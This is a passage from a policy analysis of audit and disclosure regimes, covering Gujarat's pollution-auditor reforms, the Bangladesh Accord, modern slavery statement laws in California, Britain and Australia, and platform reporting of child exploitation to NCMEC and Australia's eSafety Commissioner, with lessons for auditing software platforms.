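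The share of readings that met the legal limits, however, rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The worst polluters had cut their emissions but mostly remained above the limit. This may be because plants that were only slightly over had little to fear from an honest report. When a plant's pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in under 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above ten times the limit.

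The experiment tested the reforms together, so it cannot show how much each part contributed, but it offers some clues. Auditors' reported pollution levels jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent backcheck. Duflo and colleagues also argue that each part depends on the others. A higher fee alone pays a dishonest auditor more, and a randomly assigned auditor whom nobody checks can still take a bribe. Backchecks do less good if plants can still reward lenient auditors with more work. A lawmaker who adopts only the cheapest part therefore can't assume that it will deliver a proportionate share of the benefit.

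The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. The study covered only two years, in which the people doing the backchecks had little time to become friendly with the auditors.

### Who pays, and for what

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official has any say. The plant still pays, but at a fixed price. This suggests that the usual complaint, that the audited company pays its auditor, matters less than whether the company can reward a favourable report by choosing the auditor, hiring the firm again or making payment depend on the result. Pakistan's subsidy rewarded a favourable report even though the money came from the state.

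India's national government applied only part of this lesson. Its Environment Audit Rules of 2025 create a nationwide profession of certified auditors, partly because 5,671 of the state pollution boards' 11,562 posts were vacant. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign projects by random selection and bar auditors with financial, family or past consulting ties to a project. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave fees to later government guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* concludes that the rules do not correct the underlying incentives. It proposes that regulators re-check a random subset of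 audits, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Some people expect auditors' concern for their reputations to keep them honest without other reforms. A well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal than an obscure one, and Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a market with few firms have stronger reasons to be honest, even when clients hire them. They add that such a market probably still needs a regulator, judging by recent American history, including the credit rating agencies' failures before the 2008 financial crisis. RINA had been in business since 1861 when it certified the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, weeks before the 2012 fire that killed more than 250 people there.

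### The Bangladesh Accord

After Rana Plaza, unions and labour campaigners wanted to replace the private audit with an agreement that would bind the buyers. In May 2013, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract that let the unions take a brand to arbitration for breaking it. The Accord employed its own engineers to inspect structures, wiring and fire safety, and it published their report on each factory, with deadlines for repairs. If an owner refused to make the repairs, the signatory brands had to stop buying from that factory.

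The Accord addressed the faults in the earlier audits. Its engineers' inspections covered the building itself, and factories could not choose a more lenient inspector. Workers could read the findings. The reports also carried the threat of lost orders, which the certifiers' reports had not. Brands paid for the inspections, which created its own conflict of interest, since a brand with a delivery due the next month might prefer not to learn about a cracked column. Giving unions an equal role in running the Accord was meant to counter that.

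Factory owners objected that foreign buyers were demanding expensive repairs while still pressing for low prices. The Accord required brands to make sure suppliers could afford the repairs, for example through loans or better terms, but did not require them to pay the full cost. Many owners and officials also resented foreign companies and unions doing what they considered the Bangladeshi state's job. These complaints have some merit. A buyer can threaten a supplier without answering to Bangladeshi voters, and a state that leaves inspection to foreign buyers may never build a good inspectorate.

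In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, tested whether pressure from buyers works. She partnered with the Accord's rival, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which North American companies such as Walmart and Target set up without unions as signatories. Since 2013, Bangladeshi law had required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. Boudreau worked with 29 multinational buyers to enforce that rule at some of their suppliers and not yet at others. An earlier version, Boudreau (2020), describes 84 factories, 41 of which were randomly chosen for enforcement.

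Compliance with the committee law improved significantly. VoxDev's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws*, Boudreau's own summary, reports that this led to a small but statistically significant improvement in indicators of factory safety. Columbia Business School's *Improving workplace safety* adds that efficiency did not detectably fall. The result supports the idea behind the Accord, that suppliers respond when buyers insist. The trial did not test the Accord's structural inspections, which cost far more than committees and aimed to prevent rare catastrophes that a trial with 84 factories could hardly detect.

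The Accord was meant to be temporary. The International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards* explains that the multinationals and the Bangladeshi government originally divided responsibility for safety in the industry for five years. In 2020 the Accord's work in Bangladesh passed to the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, in which factory owners share control with brands and unions. This answers the complaint that outsiders were in charge, but it gives the inspected companies a say over their inspectors. The brands' binding commitments continue in a successor agreement, the International Accord.

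### Applying these lessons to software

Random assignment would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could approve a list of auditors and randomly assign one to each platform for a fixed term, so that the company could neither pick a lenient firm nor drop a severe one. Companies can now do both, and X, formerly Twitter, has already changed its auditor under the EU's Digital Services Act. The difficulty would be finding enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and each visit took about a day. Far fewer firms can examine a large social network's ranking system, and some of them already sell the company other services. A new auditor would also need months to understand the system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex work such as financial audits, which seems sensible here too.

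A central pool would also be fairly simple, since a regulator could charge each company a levy and pay the auditors from it. Setting the fee would be harder. In Gujarat the researchers could work from the regulator's standard charges for taking samples, but nobody has a price list for auditing a ranking system. If the fee is too low, auditors will skip work, as those who sold pollution reports for less than the cost of the measurements did.

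Re-checks suit some questions much better than others. In the invented example of the two language groups, a second team could review 100 of the sampled suspensions without seeing the auditor's answers. If the auditor had found 5 mistakes among them and the second team found 20, the regulator would have good reason to question the audit. But reviewers can honestly disagree because moderation rules leave room for judgement, so the regulator would first need to know how often careful reviewers usually differ.

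For a ranking system, the company would have to keep records of what it showed users and preserve the version of the software that produced those results, because otherwise the second team would be testing a different system. Clothing factories often know when inspectors are coming, and a platform could likewise behave well towards test accounts that it recognises. Auditors could limit this by checking a random sample of past decisions, which is harder to manipulate if the records are complete.

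Paying platform auditors for accuracy can work only where a question has something like a correct answer. Laboratories that test the same water should get similar numbers, but two careful auditors may disagree about whether a platform has taken "reasonable" steps to protect teenagers. A bonus for agreement would then reward auditors for guessing what a colleague will write, which would likely lead to bland reports. Regulators would need to set precise audit criteria before they could pay for accuracy, and some of the most important questions may never become precise enough.

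The Accord's repair deadlines and published findings could apply to software, though publication would need some care. Publicly reporting that a factory lacks a fire door endangers nobody, but a full account of how a spam filter fails would help spammers. The regulator could receive the whole report and publish only the finding, the deadline and whether the company met it. Private interviews away from the workplace would also suit moderators, couriers and engineers, who may have as much to fear from their managers as garment workers do, although they rarely face death threats.

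The threat of lost orders will work only for some software. Employers buy hiring tools from vendors, so a group of large employers could agree to drop any vendor that refused to fix a proven fault. A social network has many small advertisers and no comparable buyers, so penalties would have to come from the regulator. If the regulator punishes only the most extreme failures, as in Gujarat, platforms with moderate failures may change nothing even after an honest audit.

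## Modern slavery statements in California, the United Kingdom and Australia

California, the United Kingdom and Australia require large companies to publish what they do about modern slavery among their suppliers. The aim is to reach thousands of workplaces at once, whereas a factory audit covers only one. Modern slavery includes slavery, forced labour, debt bondage and similar exploitation. In *Albanese Government combatting modern slavery*, Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, cites an estimate that 50 million people live in modern slavery.

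Readers mostly find the statements vague, and many British companies have broken the law without penalty. Yet a study of companies' conduct rather than their statements found that suppliers treated workers better after California's law. Britain and Australia are both rewriting their laws, and the main argument is over whether to improve the statements or require companies to act.

### The three laws

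California passed its Transparency in Supply Chains Act in 2010. According to Fashtrax's *California Transparency in Supply Chains Act (CTSCA)*, a legal guide hosted by Manchester Metropolitan University, the Act covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and take at least $100 million a year worldwide. They must disclose their efforts, if any, on verification, audits, certification, internal accountability and training. A company that audits its suppliers must disclose whether the audits are independent, but a company that does no audits can comply by reporting that it does none.

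The California duty covers only direct supply chains. *A Corporate Human Rights Due Diligence Law for California* (Gamble, 2022) opens with Raphael, a Congolese boy who left school and went to dig for cobalt when his family could no longer pay the $6 monthly fee. Cobalt usually passes through several traders and refiners before it reaches a phone battery, so a phone company could answer under all five headings without mentioning the mines.

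Section 54 of Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires companies in every sector with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement. The Act lists six optional topics, including policies, risk assessment and training, and a company may lawfully state that it has taken no steps. The idea was that few companies would want to publish such an admission. *Transparency in supply chains*, the Home Office's guidance to companies, still refers to inspiring a "race to the top". But a company with little to report can avoid embarrassment by describing a written policy and a staff training video.

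Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018 partly corrected this by making the main topics compulsory. It also covers government bodies and puts the statements on a public register.

| | California | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2010 | 2015 | 2018 |
| Who reports | Large retailers and manufacturers | Companies with turnover of £36 million or more | Public and private bodies with revenue of A$100 million or more |
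| Content | Five compulsory topics | Six optional topics | Compulsory topics |
| Form | Notice on the company's website | Yearly signed statement | Yearly signed statement on a government register |
| Sanction | Court order, at the attorney general's request | Court order, at a minister's request | Public naming by a minister |
| Independent audit of the statement | Not required | Not required | Not required |

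An audit would add little while the laws require so little of companies. Suppose a furniture retailer with 500 suppliers writes that it has a policy against forced labour, trains its buyers and asks every supplier to sign a code of conduct. An auditor could confirm each claim, and readers still would not know whether anyone had visited a factory or spoken to a worker. Readers would learn more from how many suppliers the retailer visited, how many cases of forced labour it found and what happened to the workers. These figures would need careful interpretation, because a company that finds ten cases may have looked harder than one that finds none, and the same problem affects a platform's count of removed posts.

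### What readers found in the statements

The largest review of British statements is *UK Modern Slavery Act* (2021) by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaigning organisation that ran the only public collection of the statements at the time. The review draws on more than 16,000 statements from five years and reports that 40% of companies persistently failed to comply. No company had faced an injunction, the court order that is the Act's only sanction, or any administrative penalty. In 2026 the law firm Clifford Chance still knew of no injunction, according to its briefing *Proposed reforms to strengthen corporate reporting under the UK Modern Slavery Act*.

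The 40% figure refers to legal compliance. A company can comply by stating that it has done nothing, so the other 60% did not necessarily do anything useful. The Centre found that companies wrote in general terms and did not address the risks in their own sectors and regions. It blamed the lack of compulsory topics for the statements.

Other reviews were also critical. In 2022, Lancaster University examined 100 listed companies for the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's accounting regulator. About one in ten had published no statement, and only about a third of the statements were clear and easy to read. Smaller firms are unlikely to do better, since these were large companies with legal departments and accountability to investors. In California, the non-profit evaluator Development International graded the disclosures of 1,504 companies on legal compliance and on the active steps they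 described taking against trafficking. Supply Chain Management Review's *New Report on Slavery in the Supply Chain Focuses on California* reports an average score of 31% for active steps.

All these reviews graded documents, and none compared the companies with similar ones that had no duty to report, so they cannot establish whether the law made workers better off. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre nevertheless concluded that the Act had not significantly improved companies' conduct. It may well be right, but it campaigns for stronger laws, and a vague statement is only indirect evidence about conduct in a factory.

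Official reviewers have largely agreed. John McMillan reviewed the Australian law's first three years for the government and reported in 2023 that there was no hard evidence of meaningful change for people living in modern slavery. In Britain, a review commissioned by the home secretary in 2019 and a House of Lords committee in 2024 both criticised the optional content and the lack of penalties. BIICL's *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill*, a brief from a London legal research institute, says the government accepted most of their recommendations but, until 2026, acted only on those that needed no new law. Britain's Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner wrote in December 2025 that companies could comply with the Act "without taking meaningful action".

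### Better suppliers after California's law

The accounting researcher Guoman She studied companies' conduct directly in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (2022). California's law covered only some companies, so she could subtract the change at companies it didn't cover from the change at those it did, as Christensen and colleagues did with American mines. Boston College's *Mandatory nonfinancial disclosure increases supply chain transparency*, a research brief that appears to describe the same study, reports a sample of 1,500 companies between 2005 and 2016, with nearly 10,000 yearly observations.

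Companies covered by the law did more due diligence afterwards, although it required only disclosure. The University of Hong Kong's *Power to the Stakeholders*, a summary of research done there, reports that their suppliers' human rights performance improved by 15% and that suppliers broke labour laws less often. Some companies dropped bad suppliers or took on good ones. The 15% is a change in a performance measure, not a 15% fall in the number of people working under duress.

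The improvement was larger at companies that campaign groups monitored, at companies with more socially minded institutional investors, and where customers cared more about such issues. It was also larger where suppliers were in countries with a high risk of labour abuse. The summary suggests that companies acted early because they expected campaigners to read their disclosures and expose them. This fits the studies of American mines and workplaces, where publicity worked through investors and organised workers who could use it.

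Two other studies suggest that California's law mattered to companies. In *Mandated Social Disclosure*, Birkey, Guidry and colleagues (2016) examined 105 retailers subject to the Act and found that their share prices fell when it passed, apparently because investors expected it to be costly. Yu (2024) found that covered companies went on to buy more businesses in their own supply chains, especially suppliers, than comparable companies did. Yu argues that the law made it riskier and more expensive to depend on outside suppliers. Owning a factory gives a company more control over conditions there, but does not guarantee that it will improve them.

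The fire at Ali Enterprises and the collapse of Rana Plaza both happened during the period Guoman She studied, and they embarrassed clothing brands far more than, say, software firms. Unless the comparison companies came under similar pressure, some of the improvement may be due to the disasters. A study of this kind also can only cover suppliers whose names and records are public, which probably leaves out many of the small subcontractors where forced labour is hardest to detect.

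A company's suppliers can also improve on average without any worker being better off. If a company replaces its worst supplier with a better one, its average rises, but the abandoned factory may carry on as before and sell to a less careful buyer. The most important open question about the result is whether this happened often, because the law's purpose was to help workers.

### Why conduct might improve when statements do not

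These findings conflict less than they seem to. The reviewers assessed the quality of the statements and found most of them poor, while Guoman She measured how much suppliers' conduct changed. A 15% improvement from a low starting point can still leave conditions bad. A company's lawyers may also prefer a bland statement even when its buyers are quietly dropping suppliers, because a campaigner could disprove any specific claim.

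The laws also cover different companies. California's applies to retailers and manufacturers, many of which sell under names that shoppers recognise. Britain's also includes law firms, hauliers and software companies, most of which campaigners have never investigated. If disclosure works mainly on companies under scrutiny, the average change across all British firms will look small even if some well-known brands have changed a lot.

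The University of Hong Kong's summary also credits California's standard format, which lets outsiders compare companies. Australia's compulsory topics serve much the same purpose, but McMillan still found no hard evidence that workers had benefited. A fixed format probably helps people who are already determined to read the statements, but it cannot make more people want to read them.

This suggests that a law requiring platforms to publish descriptive reports would have the most effect on the few services that journalists and researchers already study. A lesser-known marketplace or dating app could publish the same report and face no further scrutiny. Platforms also have no close equivalent to dropping a bad supplier, one of the cheaper responses open to California's retailers. If a ranking system causes the harm, the company has to change its own product.

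### The British bill

On 30 June 2026 the British government introduced the Immigration and Asylum Bill, which is mostly about asylum but would also change the duty to publish statements. Clifford Chance explains that the six optional topics would become compulsory. A company that had taken no steps on one of them would have to say so and explain why. The signatory would have to declare the statement accurate to the best of their knowledge and belief. Companies would have six months after the end of their financial year to publish.

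The bill would also extend the duty to public authorities with large budgets. Every organisation would have to submit its statement to the government electronically. The law firm Osborne Clarke says this should make it easier to see who has not filed (*UK Immigration and Asylum Bill transforms modern slavery reporting by businesses*, 2026).

Ministers could set fines for companies that broke these rules without a reasonable excuse. As introduced, the bill capped them at £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum would be almost 3% of turnover for the smallest company covered, which has a turnover of £36 million, and £50 million for a retailer with sales of £5 billion. Fines of this size would be a more serious penalty than an injunction, which nobody seems to have sought. They would need further regulations before they could apply.

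However, the fines would punish bad reporting, not forced labour. Osborne Clarke points out that a business with no modern slavery programme could still comply by saying so in a statement signed by a director. The accuracy declaration has a similar gap, since a director whose company has never looked for forced labour can honestly declare that they know of none. BIICL expects the bill to increase the number of statements but not to improve their quality much.

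The government's own analysis does little to counter this. On 11 August 2026 the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the evidence behind new rules, rated the bill's impact assessment "not fit for purpose". The committee's *RPC opinion* (2026) states that the rating is not a judgement on the policy itself. According to EIN's *RPC gives ‘red’, ‘not fit for purpose’ rating for two measures*, a report from an immigration-law news service, the statement reforms were one of the two measures that led to the rating. The Home Office had not shown why it preferred them to credible alternatives, had recorded most impacts as uncertain, and had not properly explained its estimates of the cost to business.

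The bill has still moved quickly. The House of Commons backed it by 264 votes to 90 on 13 July at second reading, the first main debate. The Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) record that it reached the House of Lords on 18 November, with the rules on statements now in clauses 51 to 56.

### Australia's proposed crime

On 16 July 2026 the Australian government announced plans to create a criminal offence for companies with revenue above A$100 million that fail to prevent modern slavery in their supply chains. It also plans civil penalties for breaking the existing reporting rules.

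The Attorney-General's Department's *Strengthening Australia’s legislative response to modern slavery in supply chains* (2026), an August consultation paper, sets out how the offence might work. Prosecutors would first have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that slavery, servitude, forced labour or debt bondage had occurred, although nobody would need to have been convicted of it. They would then have to link that crime to the goods, services or labour the company bought, and probably to something the company did or failed to do. The paper gives the example of a buyer whose demands on price and delivery are so severe that a supplier cannot meet them lawfully.

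Once prosecutors had proved this much, the company could defend itself by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the abuse. The burden would be on the company because it holds the records of its own checks. The maximum fine could match the one for failing to prevent foreign bribery, which is A$36.4 million or three times the benefit gained from the crime, whichever is greater. If the benefit can't be determined, 10% of annual turnover is used in place of three times the benefit.

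The paper's choice between absolute liability and recklessness could decide whether the offence works. The department leans towards absolute liability, under which prosecutors would not have to prove that the company knew anything. Under recklessness, they would have to prove that the company was aware of a substantial risk and took it without justification. A company that avoided asking questions would be relatively safe under that test, but would struggle to defend itself under absolute liability with a reasonable-steps defence, because it would have no steps to show.

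Much would also depend on what courts accepted as reasonable steps. Many companies would presumably point to social audits of their suppliers, but the Ali Enterprises factory had recently been certified when it burned. If a certificate were enough, the offence would increase demand for the kind of audit that failed there. The minister would have to publish guidance on reasonable steps, and the department promises that it will not be a "checkbox" exercise.

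The consultation closed on 25 September 2026. The offence did not yet have final government approval, and the paper proposes a delay of 12 to 18 months before the offence takes effect. Companies are therefore unlikely to face it before 2028.

Concern about the quality of statements was one reason for the announcement, but years of critical reviews had not produced a penalty, and the prospect of an American tariff may have helped to bring one about. Walk Free (2026), an anti-slavery organisation, notes that the announcement came just before a deadline for Australia to show the United States that it was acting against imports made with forced labour. The reform might reduce a proposed American tariff on Australian exports from 12.5% to 10%. BSS's *Australia to toughen modern slavery penalty after US tariff threat* (2026), a wire report, also linked the penalty to the tariff threat in its headline.

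### Disclosure or due diligence

The case for going beyond disclosure rests partly on fairness. A company that pays for proper checks has higher costs than a rival that only publishes a statement, and a binding duty would narrow that gap. The *Immigration and Asylum Bill Policy Brief* (2026) from Britain's Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner makes a similar argument about countries, warning that the UK is "becoming a dumping ground for forced labour goods" as others tighten their rules. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre would replace the emphasis on reporting with legal liability for failing to prevent abuses, bans on imports made with forced labour, and similar conditions for companies that sell to the government.

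Business groups mostly accept the aim but dispute the method. Kelly (2026), in *“Red tape”: Modern Slavery Act overhaul worries industry*, reported for a fashion trade magazine that the Business Council of Australia argued criminal penalties put paperwork ahead of solving the problem. This is also the main complaint about the existing statements, which somewhat weakens the objection, but the worry has some basis. A company that fears prosecution may spend its money on documents that would help in court. *Attorney General and Anti-Slavery Commissioner quietly explore options for modern slavery reform*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), takes a milder position. The institute supported many of the earlier proposals in principle, including proportionate enforcement, but warned against burdens that would distract boards.

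Australian officials heard a similar range of views when they consulted 630 people and organisations between July 2025 and April 2026. The Attorney-General's Department's *Modern Slavery Act consultations* records broad support for powers against clear breaches, such as failing to file a statement, and mixed views on penalties in general. Participants generally supported due diligence in line with United Nations principles, but there were warnings that companies often cannot see far down their supply chains. Some participants feared that official warnings about high-risk industries could damage relationships with suppliers and make abuses harder to remedy. The same objection applies to a criminal offence, because the buyer with the most power to improve a factory may be the first to leave if that is the safest response to a suspicion.

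An offence could also make the statements worse, because a company that reports finding forced labour might be giving the police their first lead. Aviation regulators avoid this kind of risk by keeping reports confidential. The Australian government is considering deferred prosecution agreements partly to address this risk. Under these agreements, prosecutors suspend a case while the company meets agreed conditions, which could include paying victims and improving its checks. Companies would have some reason to come forward, though critics may see the agreements as letting companies pay to avoid a conviction.

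Australia's Anti-Slavery Commissioner, Chris Evans, welcomed the offence in July as a step forward, but by October he argued that the reforms fell short. EWTN News' *Australia’s antislavery chief, who praised Catholics as ‘national leader,’ says reforms fall* (2026) reports that he wants the law to require large companies to find and fix forced labour in their supply chains. Rowland had presented the offence as a way to encourage prevention "without prescriptive compliance obligations".

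The practical difference between Evans and Rowland is what a regulator would have to prove. The offence requires proof to a criminal standard that forced labour took place, often in a foreign factory where Australian police have no authority and witnesses may be afraid to speak. Under a due diligence duty, a regulator could act against the furniture retailer with 500 suppliers just because it had never checked any of them. That is much easier to prove, and it would allow action before anyone came to harm. But companies might learn to produce evidence of checking, as they learned to produce statements, so the regulator would need to examine some suppliers itself.

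Britain has not chosen either option. Osborne Clarke reports that a member of the House of Lords introduced a rival bill in June 2026 that includes criminal liability, penalties of up to 10% of global turnover and a duty to prevent human rights and environmental harm. Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support. The government has also reviewed its approach to business conduct abroad, and BIICL says the findings are with ministers.

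The European Union adopted a due diligence duty, then narrowed it in 2026. The duty will now cover only companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It applies from July 2029, so it will be some years before anyone can compare its results with those of California's much simpler law.

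## Reports of child exploitation and trafficking on platforms

Companies write modern slavery statements largely in their own words, but two duties on online child sexual exploitation leave them less freedom. American law requires platforms to report suspected offences to a national tip line when they become aware of them. Australian law lets a regulator send platforms questions about how they look for such offences. Google, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies are subject to both. Evidence unsealed in an American lawsuit in November 2025 offers a way to test these duties, because it concerned an alleged Meta rule about accounts involved in sex trafficking.

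### The American tip line

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation, has run the CyberTipline since 1998. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material (images and videos of abuse) if they become aware of it on their services. NCMEC tries to work out where the offence happened and passes the report to the police there. About 77% of the reports in 2025 concerned users outside the United States.

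Companies must report child exploitation when they become aware of it, but the law does not require them to look for it. One reason is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits government searches. If Congress ordered companies to search their users' files, defendants could argue that the companies were acting as government agents, and courts might exclude the evidence.

Many companies voluntarily search for images of child abuse, often by hash matching. Software turns an image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that analysts have already confirmed as abuse. NCMEC offers companies a list of 12.1 million hashes. By the end of 2025, more than 2,000 companies were registered with its tip line, but only 78 had chosen to use the list. Just over 300 companies made any report that year, and five of them made more than three quarters of the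 total. A company that makes few reports may have little abuse on its service, or it may not be searching for it.

The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to cover child sex trafficking and online enticement. Enticement means communicating with someone believed to be a child in order to commit a sexual offence or an abduction. It includes sextortion, in which an offender threatens to share intimate images unless the victim sends money or more images.

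### Why trafficking reports rose

NCMEC's tip line received 21.3 million reports in 2025, up from 20.5 million in 2024. Trafficking reports rose much faster. Online platforms submitted 8,480 in 2023, the last full year before the Act, and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*. Including reports from the public, the 2025 trafficking total was more than 113,500, up 323% from 2024.

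These figures imply about 27,000 trafficking reports in 2024. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake-up call* gives a total of 5,976 for the first half of that year, so most must have arrived in the second half, after the Act became law. This timing suggests that the increase was probably due to the Act rather than a rise in trafficking.

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen, what share of them the company notices, and what share of those it reports. Suppose 1,000 trafficking incidents happen on a website each year. The company notices 200 and voluntarily reports 20. Once the law requires it to report all 200, the count rises tenfold, although neither trafficking nor detection has changed. If the company then buys better software and notices 400, the count doubles, even though children may well be safer.

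NCMEC's *Seeing what others can't* makes the same point, explaining that only a handful of companies reported trafficking before the Act and that the increase "does not mean the harm suddenly began". The timing supports this but can't rule out some real growth in trafficking. Some of the new reports may also be mistaken, since a company with a legal duty to report has good reason to submit doubtful cases.

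A fall in reports can be equally misleading. *A baseline for online safety transparency* (2025), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, cites NCMEC's finding that end-to-end encryption has contributed to a decrease in reports. This encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company carrying it can detect less abuse.

### Thin reports and triage

Local police have had to handle some of the increase. *Arkansas State Police warns of surge in online child exploitation*, a report by the local radio station New Country 102.9, gives preliminary state figures for 2025 of 5,653 enticement reports, up 490%. The state's task force investigated 391 sextortion cases, compared with 16 in 2020. It recorded five child sex trafficking cases, up 150%. The police attributed part of the rise to the REPORT Act.

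Officers can do little with a report that doesn't indicate who was involved or where. NCMEC found that more than 10% of companies' reports in 2025 contained too little information to locate the offence. Federal police can still read these reports, but NCMEC cannot refer them to a local force. It named twelve companies where more than half of reports had this problem, including Zoom, the dating app Grindr, the chatbot company Character Technologies and Elon Musk's X.AI. Grindr, X.AI and Amazon AI Services had improved significantly by early 2026. They improved before NCMEC published the list, so the change may owe more to its direct complaints to companies whose reports consistently lack detail than to the list's publication.

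The total number of reports linked to generative AI can be misleading. It rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had detected possible abuse images in data for training AI models. Those reports contained nothing that police could use to find an offender or a victim. About 182,000 reports, fewer than one in eight, involved people who possessed AI-generated abuse material or had made or tried to make it. Outsiders often can't separate these categories. *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a news article, notes that large AI developers such as Google publish how many reports they make but not what share of them relates to AI.

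NCMEC therefore spends much of its effort deciding what needs attention first. Its analysts label new images by the type of abuse and the child's likely age, and software recognises the same files when they arrive again. This saves a lot of work, because only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. One child's images have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. In 2025 NCMEC passed more than 53,000 reports to police as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, about one in 400.

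Those 53,000 reports are the best argument for the American reporting duty, which exists mainly to help police find victims and offenders. The number of reports is a poor way to judge a platform, because it rises when a company improves its detection.

### Australia's set questions

Australia's eSafety Commissioner asks companies how they look for abuse. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, the government sets Basic Online Safety Expectations, such as taking reasonable steps to keep a service safe. These expectations are largely unenforceable, but companies must answer the Commissioner's transparency notices or risk a fine. Separate, enforceable industry codes and standards now also cover child abuse material.

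The Commissioner sent the first notices in August 2022. The notice Twitter received in February 2023 had 31 questions, most of which asked first for a yes, a no or a number, and then for an explanation. A third set of notices, in July 2024, required Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp to report every six months for two years.

The published answers let readers compare companies on the same question. According to eSafety's *World-first report shows leading tech companies are not doing enough*, Snap took an average of four minutes to respond to a user's report of child exploitation in 2022, while Microsoft took two days, or 19 days if a case needed a second review. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2023) disclosed that the share of abuse material Twitter detected proactively had fallen from 90% to 75% in the three months after Musk bought the company.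 Twitter told the Commissioner that the figure had since improved. Google offered other companies its own tool for recognising known abuse videos but did not use it on Gmail.

eSafety also asked about staffing. After a separate notice about online hate, its *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) reported that Twitter had cut its trust and safety engineers from 279 to 55 between October 2022 and May 2023. Tip-line totals would not have shown this cut. Having fewer safety engineers might even have reduced the number of reports, which could be mistaken for progress.

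Sometimes a company's failure to answer was the most useful finding. In the round published in August 2025, Apple and Google did not break down their safety staff by category, and both said they did not have the figures. eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge* adds that Apple's services and YouTube did not track how many user reports of child sexual abuse they received. Without that count, a company can hardly know whether it is handling the reports quickly enough.

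The main weakness of the Australian system is that it depends on companies' honesty and record-keeping. The law requires companies to answer truthfully, but eSafety acknowledges that it did not run technical tests of every answer. After the 2023 report came out, X (formerly Twitter) corrected its answer about detecting abuse in livestreams and attributed the mistake to an "inadvertent error".

### The penalty against X

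eSafety's *Second set of tech giants falling short in tackling child sexual exploitation* reports that X left some answers blank, including how long it took to respond to reports of child exploitation and which tools it used to find abuse material. Google answered some questions with generic information and received a formal warning. The Commissioner considered X's failures more serious and issued X an infringement notice for A$610,500 in October 2023.

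X did not pay. It argued that it had no duty to answer because the notice had gone to Twitter, Inc., which merged into X Corp. two weeks before the deadline. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, as did three appeal judges in July 2025. If the argument had succeeded, a company might have avoided answering a notice by reorganising.

The case, *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), ended on 21 May 2026, when Justice Michael Wheelahan of the Federal Court of Australia ordered X to pay an agreed penalty of A$650,000 and A$100,000 towards the Commissioner's costs. The maximum penalty was A$687,500. X admitted that it had left five questions or parts of questions unanswered and had answered others incompletely. The judge accepted that the breach had been short, since X supplied further answers on 5 May 2023, but he wanted a penalty that was "not simply a cost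 of doing business".

This one probably was not. About two and a half years of litigation added only A$39,500, plus costs, to the original fine. Even the maximum penalty would be trivial for a company of X's size, and some companies might willingly pay it to keep an embarrassing answer private. The rulings probably matter more than the money, because they established that a new owner must still answer and that a company can't simply leave boxes blank.

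The judge kept X's full answers confidential because offenders could use details of its detection systems to evade detection. The Australian reporting duty is the more public of the two, but the regulator still publishes only its own summary.

### Did the companies change?

Repeating the questions let the Commissioner check whether companies had closed the gaps they had disclosed. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2* covers the first half of 2025, and *Periodic notice Report 3* covers the second half.

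| Company | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No matching of known abuse videos on Gmail or Chat (2023) | Began in the second half of 2025 |
| Microsoft | No detection of live abuse in Teams video calls (2022) | New tool in the second half of 2025 |
| Discord | No blocking of links to known abuse material (2023) | Began in the second half of 2025 |
| Snap | Median of 90 minutes to resolve a user's report (late 2024) | 11 minutes in the first half of 2025 |
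| Apple | No tools to detect new abuse images on iCloud (2022) | Still none in the first half of 2025 |

Snap's improvement looks less impressive beside the four minutes it reported in 2022, though the two rounds may not have measured the same thing. Other changes were reversed or came too late to matter much. Discord tested software that searches messages for language typical of sextortion, then dropped it because the results were not accurate enough. Skype introduced a tool to detect abuse in some high-risk video calls in February 2025, about three months before Microsoft closed the service.

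The notices may not have caused the improvements. Nobody has compared these companies with similar ones that received no notices, as economists did with American mines. The companies also faced lawsuits and Australia's enforceable standards during the same period. Still, several fixed specific faults that the Commissioner had publicly and repeatedly attributed to them. Google already had the technology to match videos on Gmail in 2023, so pressure of some kind probably prompted the change.

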